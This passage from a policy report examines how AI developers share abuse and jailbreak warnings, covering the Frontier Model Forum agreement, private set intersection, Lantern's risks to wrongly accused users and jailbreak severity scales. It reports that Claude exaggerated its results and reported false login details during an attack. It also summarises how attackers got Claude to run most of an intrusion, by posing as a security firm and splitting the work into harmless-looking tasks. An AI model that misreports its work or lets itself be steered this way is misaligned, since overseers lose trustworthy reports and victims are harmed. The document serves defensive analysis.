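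An ISAC has staff who know the industry and can call people. A threat exchange, such as ThreatExchange, is mainly software that lets members upload indicators in a standard format and download other members' indicators into their own systems. Google's Global Signal Exchange does something similar for scams, and in 2026 eleven companies agreed to contribute to it and draw from it. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, so five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have promised to share information about fraud through a channel separate from the Forum.

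### How much does sharing help?

Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) came close to testing this directly in *The Abuse Sharing Economy*. They studied 45 million internet addresses used to abuse six Google services, including Gmail and YouTube, during two weeks in April 2015. They found that a service's operators could have blocked an average of 14% of its abuse by using a list of addresses drawn from the other services. That is a real benefit, since the services faced quite different kinds of abuse, but most attacks on each service came from addresses that the list would not have included.

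The researchers also found that blocking every listed address would shut out far too many innocent users. A household, an office or a whole mobile network can share one address, and the owner of an infected computer may still use it to read email. A listed address is therefore a better reason to look more closely, for example by asking for a second proof of identity, than to refuse service.

All six services belonged to one company, so the study avoided most of the obstacles that competitors face, such as legal limits, delays and incompatible records. Competitors might therefore do worse than 14%, or they might do better if offenders who lose an account at one company look for the same product at another.

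Commercial and public lists of threats show how little different observers see in common. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of malware hashes. A few lists overlapped heavily, but most indicators appeared on only one. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both services. When both listed an indicator, one service listed it about a month after the other on average.

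Low overlap between two companies' data can be an argument for sharing, because each has a lot that the other lacks, but it can also mean that both are missing most of what is there. Suppose two companies each list 1,000 addresses belonging to one criminal group, and 30 addresses are on both lists. The second company has found 3% of the first company's addresses. If both lists were random samples, it would probably have found about 3% of all the group's addresses too, which puts the total at around 33,000. Sharing would nearly double each company's list, to 1,970 addresses, but that is still only about 6% of the total. Real lists are not random samples, and if the two companies watch different regions, their lists will overlap less and this calculation will overestimate how much they are both missing.

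Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. Poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. They wanted information that saved their analysts time, and judged it largely by informal impressions. An investigator with forty open cases may get more from one well-explained warning than from a million addresses. Lantern's organisers seem to have reached a similar view, since in 2024 they began to favour smaller, higher-quality uploads over bulk data.

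A later experiment shows how quality control can remove the most useful warnings. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition was a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members who pooled information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the group's list of malicious web domains. The group checked submissions automatically against existing security tools, so it listed few harmless sites by mistake. But domains that members submitted often failed the check, and the list filled up with ordinary phishing, with only between 1.4% and 3.6% of it concerning COVID-19. Existing systems had already flagged just 25% of the COVID-19 domains when they were listed, compared with 58% of the whole list.

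A group that accepts a warning only when somebody else has confirmed it will make few mistakes but learn little that is new. Lantern instead relies on human review before and after sharing. This lets through a warning that only one company could have given, but it requires more work and depends more on that company's judgement.

The 14% from Google's services is a reason not to expect too much, but it isn't a forecast for AI accounts, because these studies mostly measured internet addresses and domains.

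### Comparing lists without showing them

Lantern's participants can read the signals that others share with them. Two companies could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. With this method, an AI company could check its customers against another company's list of banned users without seeing the names of those who had never used its service.

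Exchanging ordinary hashes of email addresses would not keep the addresses private. Anyone can hash a guessed address and see whether it is on the list, and computers can try billions of guesses. The companies need a secret that stops either of them from testing guesses alone.

In one common version, each company chooses a secret number and raises hashed email addresses to that power. The method works because (xᵃ)ᵇ equals (xᵇ)ᵃ, so the companies get the same result whichever secret they apply first. In this toy example, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Company A, whose secret is 3, has banned three people whose email addresses hash to 2, 3 and 6. Company B, whose secret is 5, has two customers whose email addresses hash to 3 and 4.

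| | Hashes | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's banned users | 2, 3, 6 | 8, 4, 9 | 16, 12, 8 |
| Company B's customers | 3, 4 | 13, 12 | 12, 3 |

1. Company A raises each hash to the power of 3 and sends Company B the results, 8, 4 and 9, in a random order.
2. Company B raises those to the power of 5 and gets 16, 12 and 8, which it keeps.
3. Company B raises its own hashes to the power of 5 and sends 13 and 12 to Company A.
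4. Company A raises those to the power of 3 and returns 12 and 3 in the same order.
5. Company B compares the two sets of double-masked numbers. The number 12 is in both, and it came from its first customer, so Company A has banned that person.

Company B learns about one banned user but not who the other two are. Company A learns how many customers Company B checked, but not who they are or whether any of them matched. With numbers this small, either company could quickly work out the other's secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

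The method hides entries that do not match, but it does not check whether the matching entries belong on the list. If Company A banned someone by mistake, the protocol will pass that mistake on to Company B. A match also reveals something sensitive about Company B's customer, so the companies still need a lawful reason to make the comparison. The match alone does not show the investigator what the person did.

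Either side can also cheat by choosing its inputs. Company B could add the email addresses of journalists, politicians or a competitor's staff to its customer list and find out which of those people Company A had banned. The companies could limit the number of queries or ask an auditor to check the lists, but the protocol itself doesn't provide these safeguards. An ordinary version of the protocol also finds only exact matches, so it misses a banned user who has a new email address, just as a cryptographic hash misses a cropped picture.

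### Wrong matches and the people shut out

BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which the consultancy conducted before Lantern's launch in 2023, examined how sharing could harm innocent people. Its main concern was that a signal loses context when one company passes it to another. For example, a company might flag every conversation containing a certain keyword, and the recipients could not tell what the people in those conversations meant. The risk is greater for grooming than for abuse images, because companies and countries define grooming differently. BSR noted that some people have accused LGBT users of grooming for discussing sexual orientation or gender identity with young people.

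Many categories of AI misuse are at least as vague. The company sharing information may know, for example, that a customer asking for malware works for a security firm, but the company receiving it may never learn this. The account could also belong to a victim of theft, as with the stolen AI access key that Anthropic described.

Lantern requires each recipient to investigate for itself, which is meant to catch such errors. BSR doubted that every company would investigate with equal care, because some have few moderators and others may feel legal pressure to act on every signal. It also warned that some participants may punish users for conduct on another service.

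Even if every recipient checks carefully, the risk that someone wrongly loses an account grows with the number of recipients. Suppose a company wrongly names someone, ten recipients find that he has an account with them, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly closing it. If they decide independently, the chance that he loses at least one account is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the decisions are not really independent, because all ten investigators start from the same accusation, so he is more likely to lose several accounts together. Each closure may also look like confirmation to the next investigator.

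The user then has to appeal to each company separately. Lantern requires every participant to have an appeals process, but an appeal is useful only if the user knows what he is accused of. BSR saw a risk that companies would fail to explain their actions adequately, or be slow to restore accounts and delete incorrect signals.

Winning an appeal at the gaming company may not help him elsewhere. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it from Lantern, and even if it does, other companies will not necessarily reopen their own decisions. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but this number does not measure errors, because many removals may reflect limits on how long companies can keep data. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a removed signal. This protects the person's privacy but makes it hard to check later whether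 a mistaken signal led another company to close someone's account.

Being shut out of one game is an inconvenience, but losing email, messaging, payments and stored files together can cut a person off from work, education and friends. BSR listed these among the rights that Lantern could affect. When it later reviewed the programme's expansion to financial companies, it treated access to financial services as a gateway to other rights. Access to AI services is starting to matter in a similar way, since a programmer or small business that loses all the leading models at once may struggle to compete.

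Governments may also request the collected signals. In 2024, three participants told the Tech Coalition that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The coalition's policy is to reject such requests when it can and otherwise disclose as little as the law allows, but each company answers requests under its own policies and the laws of the countries where it works.

The Tech Coalition said at launch that it had carried out nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It now trains participants every year and reviews their compliance, and one company left the programme after failing to meet the requirements in 2024. It also said in 2023 that it would explore outside audits and access for researchers. Its 2025 report counts the accounts that companies acted on, but not appeals or the decisions they reversed, so outsiders cannot tell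 how often Lantern leads a company to punish the wrong person.

AI developers could avoid some of these problems if they planned for mistakes before they began sharing information about accounts. They could require a company that reverses a ban to notify every company that received the warning, and require each recipient to review any action it took as a result. The companies would then have to record who received and used each warning, so they would hold more data about suspected users to treat them fairly.

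## What do AI developers share with one another today?

AI developers have had a formal way to warn one another since March 2025, when the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders have to infer its terms from a few short summaries. Members also publish threat reports, contact other companies directly and brief governments. There is more evidence of what they have shared in these less formal ways than of what they have shared under the agreement.

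### The agreement of March 2025

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum helped its members learn from what other members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI released its threat reports, the Forum arranged for researchers in similar jobs at the other companies to hear about them. In the year before the signing, it also worked with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share privately and what legal protection they would need.

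The agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum says the agreement is for the most serious risks that are distinctive to frontier AI, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of the abuse that investigators find, such as romance scams, is therefore probably outside its scope. Even the password-stealing program that the man in the first section wanted may not be advanced enough to count.

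The Frontier Model Forum defends this narrow scope because it wants to bring together the teams building defences against a particular danger, and it thinks they will stop taking part if they have to read a lot of irrelevant material. Lantern's organisers came to favour smaller uploads for similar reasons. The disadvantage is that a serious plot can look like ordinary abuse at first, so a company may not share it until it looks serious.

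The Forum also lists nine things that a company may do with what it receives:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve systems for spotting attackers, including profiles of who they are |
| Safe development | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, for example with artificial training data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
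| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers attack the model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and help independent evaluators |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

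The Forum limits all nine to safety and security, partly to comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell each other about matters such as prices and product plans. But a safety warning can also be commercially valuable. If Company A reports that its next model is unusually good at breaking into computers, Company B learns that it should test its own model, and also that a strong competing product is on the way. Even if Company B promises to use the warning only for testing, its managers will still know about the competing product.

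The nine uses on the published list do not include passing the information to anyone else. Suppose Company A warns Company B about a customer, and Company B finds that the same person has been asking its model how to obtain a dangerous virus. Company B could report what it saw to the police. The list does not clearly allow it to add what Company A saw, though the case might not be convincing without it. The agreement may address this, since confidentiality contracts often allow disclosures that the law requires, but the summaries don't mention it.

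They also don't cover users' personal data or how someone could appeal. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. These all protect the companies. Lantern's rules on reviewing each account before acting may have weaknesses, but they are at least public.

### Does a paying customer count as a threat?

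The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a threat is about attacks on models. *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the agreement, describes threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". In a mass-casualty attack, the targets would be people, and the model would be one of the attacker's tools.

To see how much this matters, imagine four customers of Company A who all want to make a virus more dangerous:

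- One uses a stolen access key. This is unauthorised access, so Company A can share what it knows about him.
- One pretends to be a vaccine researcher and uses a jailbreak. This is manipulation, and the jailbreak is also a vulnerability that Company A can share separately.
- One asks for what he wants, is refused, and rephrases the request ten times. A lawyer could call this attempted manipulation or just persistence.
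- One pays with his own card and asks only questions that a biology student might ask. The model answers them all. He has not broken in or tricked anything.

The last customer may be the most dangerous of the four, because he got what he wanted and did little to attract attention. Company A might work out what he is planning only after weeks of conversation.

The agreement arguably covers him anyway. Developers forbid weapons work in their terms of service, so Company A could argue that his access became unauthorised when he started that work. The Forum also lists "potential threat actors" as an example of what members can share, and the permitted uses include looking for possible misuse. It would also be strange for an agreement about biological weapons to exclude the people trying to make them.

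But the argument from the terms of service makes the definition too broad. If any breach of the terms made access unauthorised, a student who used a chatbot to cheat on an essay would count as a threat to frontier AI. The examples don't settle the question either, because they illustrate the definition and may only include actors who attack models. The wording seems to come from cybersecurity, where the target is normally a computer system.

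Company A could still share a good deal about the fourth customer without naming him. If a series of innocent-looking questions gets past its safeguards, that is a weakness, and it can describe the pattern. If the answers would really help someone make a weapon, that is a capability of concern, which it could also share. Company B could then look for anyone who asks similar questions. But it might not get the customer's email address, which would let it find him the same day.

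It is therefore unclear whether the published wording covers the most important kind of warning about a person. The full agreement may be clearer, and the companies could fix the problem by adding a sentence that covers using a model to prepare serious harm. Without that sentence, an investigator who wanted to send the email address would probably have to ask a lawyer first, who would have reasons to refuse.

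### What the Forum says has moved

The Forum's February 2026 update, only about a page long, is the fullest account of the agreement's first year. In it, the Forum reports that members successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. These resources cover cyber and biological risks and include sets of test questions and guidance on how models should respond.

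The work on dual-use prompts gives some reason to hope that sharing can help with catastrophic misuse. A customer seeking dangerous information might ask how a virus spreads, and if companies agree on which answers are too dangerous to give, he will find fewer companies that will answer him. Sharing test questions also avoids the problem of personal data, because the questions aren't about any particular customer.

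In May 2026, the Forum added that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no examples. It has not published how many warnings members have sent, how long they took, how often recipients acted on them or how often a member refused a request for information. GIFCT and Lantern publish figures that are open to criticism but let outsiders see which parts of each system are busy and which are hardly used. Outsiders cannot tell whether Forum members exchange jailbreaks under their agreement every day or a few times a year, or whether one company supplies nearly all of them.

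There are reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a detailed case could teach people a jailbreak that still works on other models. Because the Forum has only six members, even a total might let readers guess which company was having trouble. But the Forum could publish the median time between finding a jailbreak and sharing it, or the percentage of shared jailbreaks that also worked on another member's model, without revealing the jailbreaks or the companies involved. The second figure would be especially useful because it would show how often one company's discovery matters to the others.

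The lack of figures is a bigger problem because the people describing the agreement's success have an interest in it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board, and members' fees pay for its work. This is normal for an industry body, and the claims may well be true, but they lack the independent evidence that exists for parts of GIFCT's and Lantern's work.

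In February the Forum promised to say more about the dual-use resources later in the year, and in May it promised to share more lessons from the agreement over the coming months. By 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* listed new work on testing models in several languages, securing AI agents, and AI agents that use biological tools, but none of the titles was for a new report on what members had shared. The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks followed in November, according to Tom's Hardware.

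### The distillation exchange

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel is to counter adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story published by Hindustan Times, reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts and identify who was behind them.

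OpenAI confirmed that it was part of an effort to share information on distillation through the Forum. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the account of the other two companies' involvement relies on unnamed sources. Unnamed sources also said that the companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. One unnamed person said US officials had estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

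Public documents make the story more believable. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law let them share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. His footnotes also show that the companies went public about distillation within two weeks of one another. OpenAI's letter to Congress and a Google report are both dated 12 February 2026. Anthropic's post is dated 23 February, and the Forum published its own brief the same day. The companies could have been responding separately to the same events, but the dates would also fit some coordination.

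The companies may be complying with antitrust law by sharing less than they would like, which would reconcile Meserole's request with the Forum's statement in February that its arrangements ensured antitrust compliance. Sharing information about distillation raises a more serious antitrust problem than sharing information about most dangers, because the companies would be working together against their own competitors. A warning about someone building a biological weapon would be much easier to defend in court.

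The exchange suggests that members can use the Forum to share information about customers who break the rules, as well as about hackers. Distillers resemble the fourth customer in some ways, because they sign up for accounts and send many ordinary-looking questions. But the resemblance is limited, because Anthropic had already barred companies under Chinese control from using Claude, so the Chinese laboratories it accused had no permission to use it. It is also unclear whether the companies exchange this information under the March 2025 agreement or a separate one.

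It is also not known how well the exchange works. The published accounts don't include the number of distillers that one company caught because of another's warning. Anthropic came closest to reporting a match when it said that partners had seen some of the same actors, but it didn't say whether those partners were Forum members. The American companies had also not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying, although large numbers of requests can show how often it is attempted. Distillation threatens the companies' own income, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate against it than against many other kinds of misuse.

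### Public reports and direct notices

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on how people abuse their models. Meserole used several of them to brief the House committee. Those reports describe groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from studying the target to stealing its data. Google found malware that used an AI model while running to write new functions as needed. Anthropic described criminals with little skill who used AI to write ransomware and sold it.

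Anyone can read a public report, including a hospital's security team or an AI developer that doesn't belong to the Forum. The attackers can read it too, so the company has to leave out whatever would help them.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it calls GTG-1002 is an example of the information that reaches other defenders. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed activity by the group, which it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned accounts, notified organisations that the group had attacked and worked with the authorities. The group had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and had split its attacks into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The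 group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them.

Another developer could use this to look for customers who claim to be testing security with permission but whose agents are probing many unrelated organisations. It could also learn where the method was weak. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

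Critics, including the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that the report had no indicators, such as internet addresses, web domains or file hashes, that a security team could look for in its own records. Outsiders therefore could not check the claim about China or the estimate of how much Claude had done alone. Anthropic also corrected the report soon after publishing it. The original said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but it had made thousands in total, often several per second. A developer that set an alarm based on the original figure would have missed the attack.

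The missing addresses were about two months old by then, so they probably would not have helped other companies block the group. But a security team can also search its old records for an address, and an organisation that Anthropic had not identified as a victim might have discovered a break-in that way. The attackers' prompts would have been more useful to other AI developers than the addresses, and would have stayed useful for longer.

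Anthropic could have privately sent the prompts to other Forum members. The agreement would very likely have covered the prompts, because the group lied to Claude to get around its safeguards. The Forum's published accounts of what members have shared do not mention the case.

Direct notices can carry details that a public report leaves out. In February 2024, more than a year before the Forum's agreement, OpenAI closed the accounts of five government-linked groups after working with Microsoft's threat intelligence team. Microsoft had tracked these groups for years through their attacks on its customers, so it could recognise names and infrastructure that OpenAI could not. It was also OpenAI's largest investor, so the two companies had more reason to trust each other than most competitors do. Since then, OpenAI has regularly said that it shares indicators with industry partners, but it usually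 doesn't name them or say what they did next.

### One actor, several models

Warning another developer about a person is useful only if that person is likely to use that developer's models too. The propaganda operation that appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports is one documented case of people using more than one developer's models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes two weaker cases, in which OpenAI could see what users intended to do elsewhere but not whether they did it. Some Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing messages with ChatGPT and asked it about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian propaganda network used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video generator.

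OpenAI and Anthropic have separately accused DeepSeek's developer of extracting answers from their models. If the accusations are correct, the company is another example of an actor using several providers. A developer that trains its model on other models' answers has a reason to do this, because different models are good at different things and it may be able to continue if one provider bans it.

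These cases show that some actors use more than one model, but not how many do. An investigator usually finds out only because a user mentions another model or because two companies publish reports on the same group, so the true number could be much larger. But the cases may also overstate how common the practice is, since companies are more likely to write up elaborate operations and an ordinary criminal may be content with one chatbot. OpenAI's remark in 2026 that the pattern may be general among threat actors is an informed guess.

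The Forum's members could measure this without naming anyone. With one version of private set intersection, two companies learn only how many entries their lists have in common. If Anthropic and OpenAI compared the email addresses and payment details of the accounts they banned last year, they would learn how often the same person had appeared on both services. The result would be a minimum, since people change their details, but it would still help the companies decide how much effort to put into sharing information about accounts.

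Some actors switch to models that no company monitors, which leaves no second company to warn. Most Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to one of these downloaded models doesn't need an account, and the developer can't see what he asks. Meserole gave this as one reason to worry about distillation. A model trained on another model's answers can gain its abilities without its safeguards, and once the developer releases it, criminals can use those abilities and no one can stop them.

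### Developers outside the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. No other company had joined by June 2026. Non-members include Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The Forum requires members to have a general-purpose model that outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least twelve months. Because the field changes so quickly, a company can be well behind the leaders and still qualify. The other conditions in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* are harder for some developers to meet. A member has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish how it evaluates those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It also has to support the Forum financially for at least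 three years.

These conditions give members some reason to trust one another with dangerous information. A company that doesn't believe in the risks may not protect a file of working jailbreaks carefully. But the conditions also exclude the companies whose safeguards may be weakest, and a person banned by all six members would have good reason to try one of those next. The Chinese laboratories have a further problem because the members are using the Forum to share information about them.

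In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it said it was working on this. When Meserole described the channel to Congress in June, he mentioned only the six members. As of 10 September, the Forum's list of publications and news included no announcement of a new participant. A private trial could be under way, but there was no public sign that a developer outside the Forum had received a warning.

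Outsiders have other ways to share information. Digital Policy Alert records that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements in May 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models. The agreements let the government evaluate models before release, sometimes with their safeguards reduced or removed, and provide for sharing information so that the companies can improve their products. If xAI found a dangerous weakness, it could tell the government, but whether Google heard about it would depend on what the government was willing and allowed to pass on.

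A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has also proposed an exchange. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the alliance, by then more than 120 organisations, had announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, quickly notify anyone affected, and study the causes together. They would turn the results into tests and detection rules that others could use.

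SAFE would differ from the Forum in who controls it. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor controlling the findings, and would cover both open and proprietary models. The proposal was still a draft when the alliance announced it. Contributors from companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Nvidia wrote the first version and asked for public comment, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.

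The alliance's members include Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on its list. Asked whether members would share information with their rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that companies would always consider whether sharing was best for them. He cited the number of participants as a sign that the alliance was serious, but that number is weak evidence that they will share anything. Without four of the largest developers, SAFE would also miss many of the incidents it most needs to learn from.

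Microsoft belongs to both groups and could pass warnings between them, but the Forum's rules may not allow it. If the list of nine permitted uses is complete, Microsoft can use a jailbreak shared by another member to protect its own models, but it can't pass it on to Mistral.

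## How can a company tell how serious another's jailbreak warning is?

A company that receives a jailbreak from another developer has to decide whether to call in its engineers that night or wait for the next update. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share jailbreaks that vary enormously in severity. One might get a model to tidy up a beginner's clumsy malware, while another might help an expert find unknown flaws in software that runs hospitals. If the sender only writes "serious", the recipient has to guess what that means. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the one before it. Such comparisons can show that one company is improving, but they don't help another decide which of two warnings from different companies to deal with first.

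Governments have to make similar comparisons. In mid-2026, the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Amazon researchers had allegedly got past the model's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls this an alleged "narrow" jailbreak, but officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how narrow or how bad it was. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that Anthropic published a draft scale when it brought Fable 5 back. The Forum released its own version in November.

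Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, but it is an awkward fit for jailbreaks. It measures what a flaw does to a computer system, while a jailbreak mostly matters for what the attacker does next with the model's help. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested CVSS and three similar systems on 56 attacks against language models, including jailbreaks. The scores barely varied from one type of attack to another, so they would be little help in ranking warnings. The raters were three language models, however, and human experts might have found more differences.

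### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the rater asks | What the ends of the axis mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has? | 0 if it adds nothing; 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
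| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into a running attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret; full marks if it is public |

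Capability gain depends on the hacking skill of the people a jailbreak helps, so one that helps only novices scores lower than one that helps experts. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak takes to use. A jailbreak could be extremely useful to an expert hacker but so fiddly that few hackers could get it to work.

The quality of the model's answers also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs enough expertise to pick out the two. Much of the judgement still comes from the attacker rather than the model, so the capability gain score falls.

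The rater scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the rater stops and assigns CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could reach a high level just by being broad, easy and public. If the score is not zero, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

The rater may then use judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something so dangerous that the output alone calls for a response, the company may have no way to fix the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another unfixed weakness.

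Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so a disagreement of one level between two companies would be large. A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times as serious if it means five.

Sharing a warning can also make its rating out of date. A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while one trusted researcher keeps it secret, but it gets the maximum score if it leaks, even though the technique hasn't changed. Each company that receives the warning could leak the jailbreak, so the sender needs a way to tell every recipient when the rating goes up.

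### The Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is very similar. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four components as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A rater scores each from 0 to 3. The Forum groups the components into severity (what an attacker could gain) and likelihood (how easily they could find and use the jailbreak).

Grouping them is useful because one total can hide the difference between two very different warnings. Here are two invented jailbreaks, with simple sums for each group:

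| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful but secret | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Weak but public | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Both add up to 7. Company B should fix the first and tell as few people as possible, since the main danger is that someone else will find it. The second will probably lead to many attempts within days, but most of them will achieve little. Anthropic's draft distinguishes between its axes in the same way but then adds all four scores together, so a company that sends only the resulting level leaves out information the recipient needs.

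Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks. Ferreira reported in Tom's Hardware that this version is not yet meant for use. A company that attaches one of these ratings to a warning now should therefore explain how it arrived at each score.

### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free, widely used Java logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, and rates how serious the jailbreak would be at different dates.

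Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak therefore gives an attacker something he can't get anywhere else, so its capability gain is high and the rater goes on to the other three axes. Even if the technique worked only on this flaw and scored 0 for breadth, the rater could still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

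Vulnerability scanners now detect Log4Shell, so an attacker who jailbreaks a model to find it learns nothing he couldn't get from an ordinary tool. Because the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find it | None | Every scanner |
| Capability gain on Anthropic's scale (0–4) | High | 0 |
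| Level on Anthropic's scale | Depends on the other axes | CJS-0 |
| Capability gain on the Forum's scale (0–3) | Probably 3 | 0 |

The last row applies the Forum's components to Anthropic's example, which the Forum did not score itself. The other three components might not change, because the technique could be just as broad and as easy to find and use as it was in 2021. The overall rating would therefore fall to zero only if a zero for capability gain overrides the other three, as it does in Anthropic's draft.

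Log4Shell is still dangerous despite its CJS-0 rating. It has a CVSS score of 10, and a hospital that never updated its software is in danger from anyone with a scanner. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) gives Log4Shell a score of only 3, because CrowdSec thinks most people who still scan for it are latecomers or security testers. CrowdSec sells data on live attacks, so it has an interest in showing that CVSS is not enough. But the three scores are compatible, since CVSS measures how bad the flaw is, CrowdSec's score measures how much attackers are using it, and CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds.

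The example also suggests how a rating could be too low. A responsible researcher may test a jailbreak on an old, well-known flaw because she doesn't want to create a new weapon. A rater who looks only at what the model produced will score the capability gain as zero, and the scoring will stop before anyone considers breadth, even though the same jailbreak might also get the model to find flaws that nobody knows about. A careful rater would try harder tasks before giving a zero, and Company B should ask which tasks the sender tried.

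### Which tools count as existing ones?

How serious a jailbreak is rated depends on what the rater thinks attackers can already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of this baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". It also compares Fable 5 with other widely available models when discussing which vulnerabilities Fable 5 should refuse to look for.

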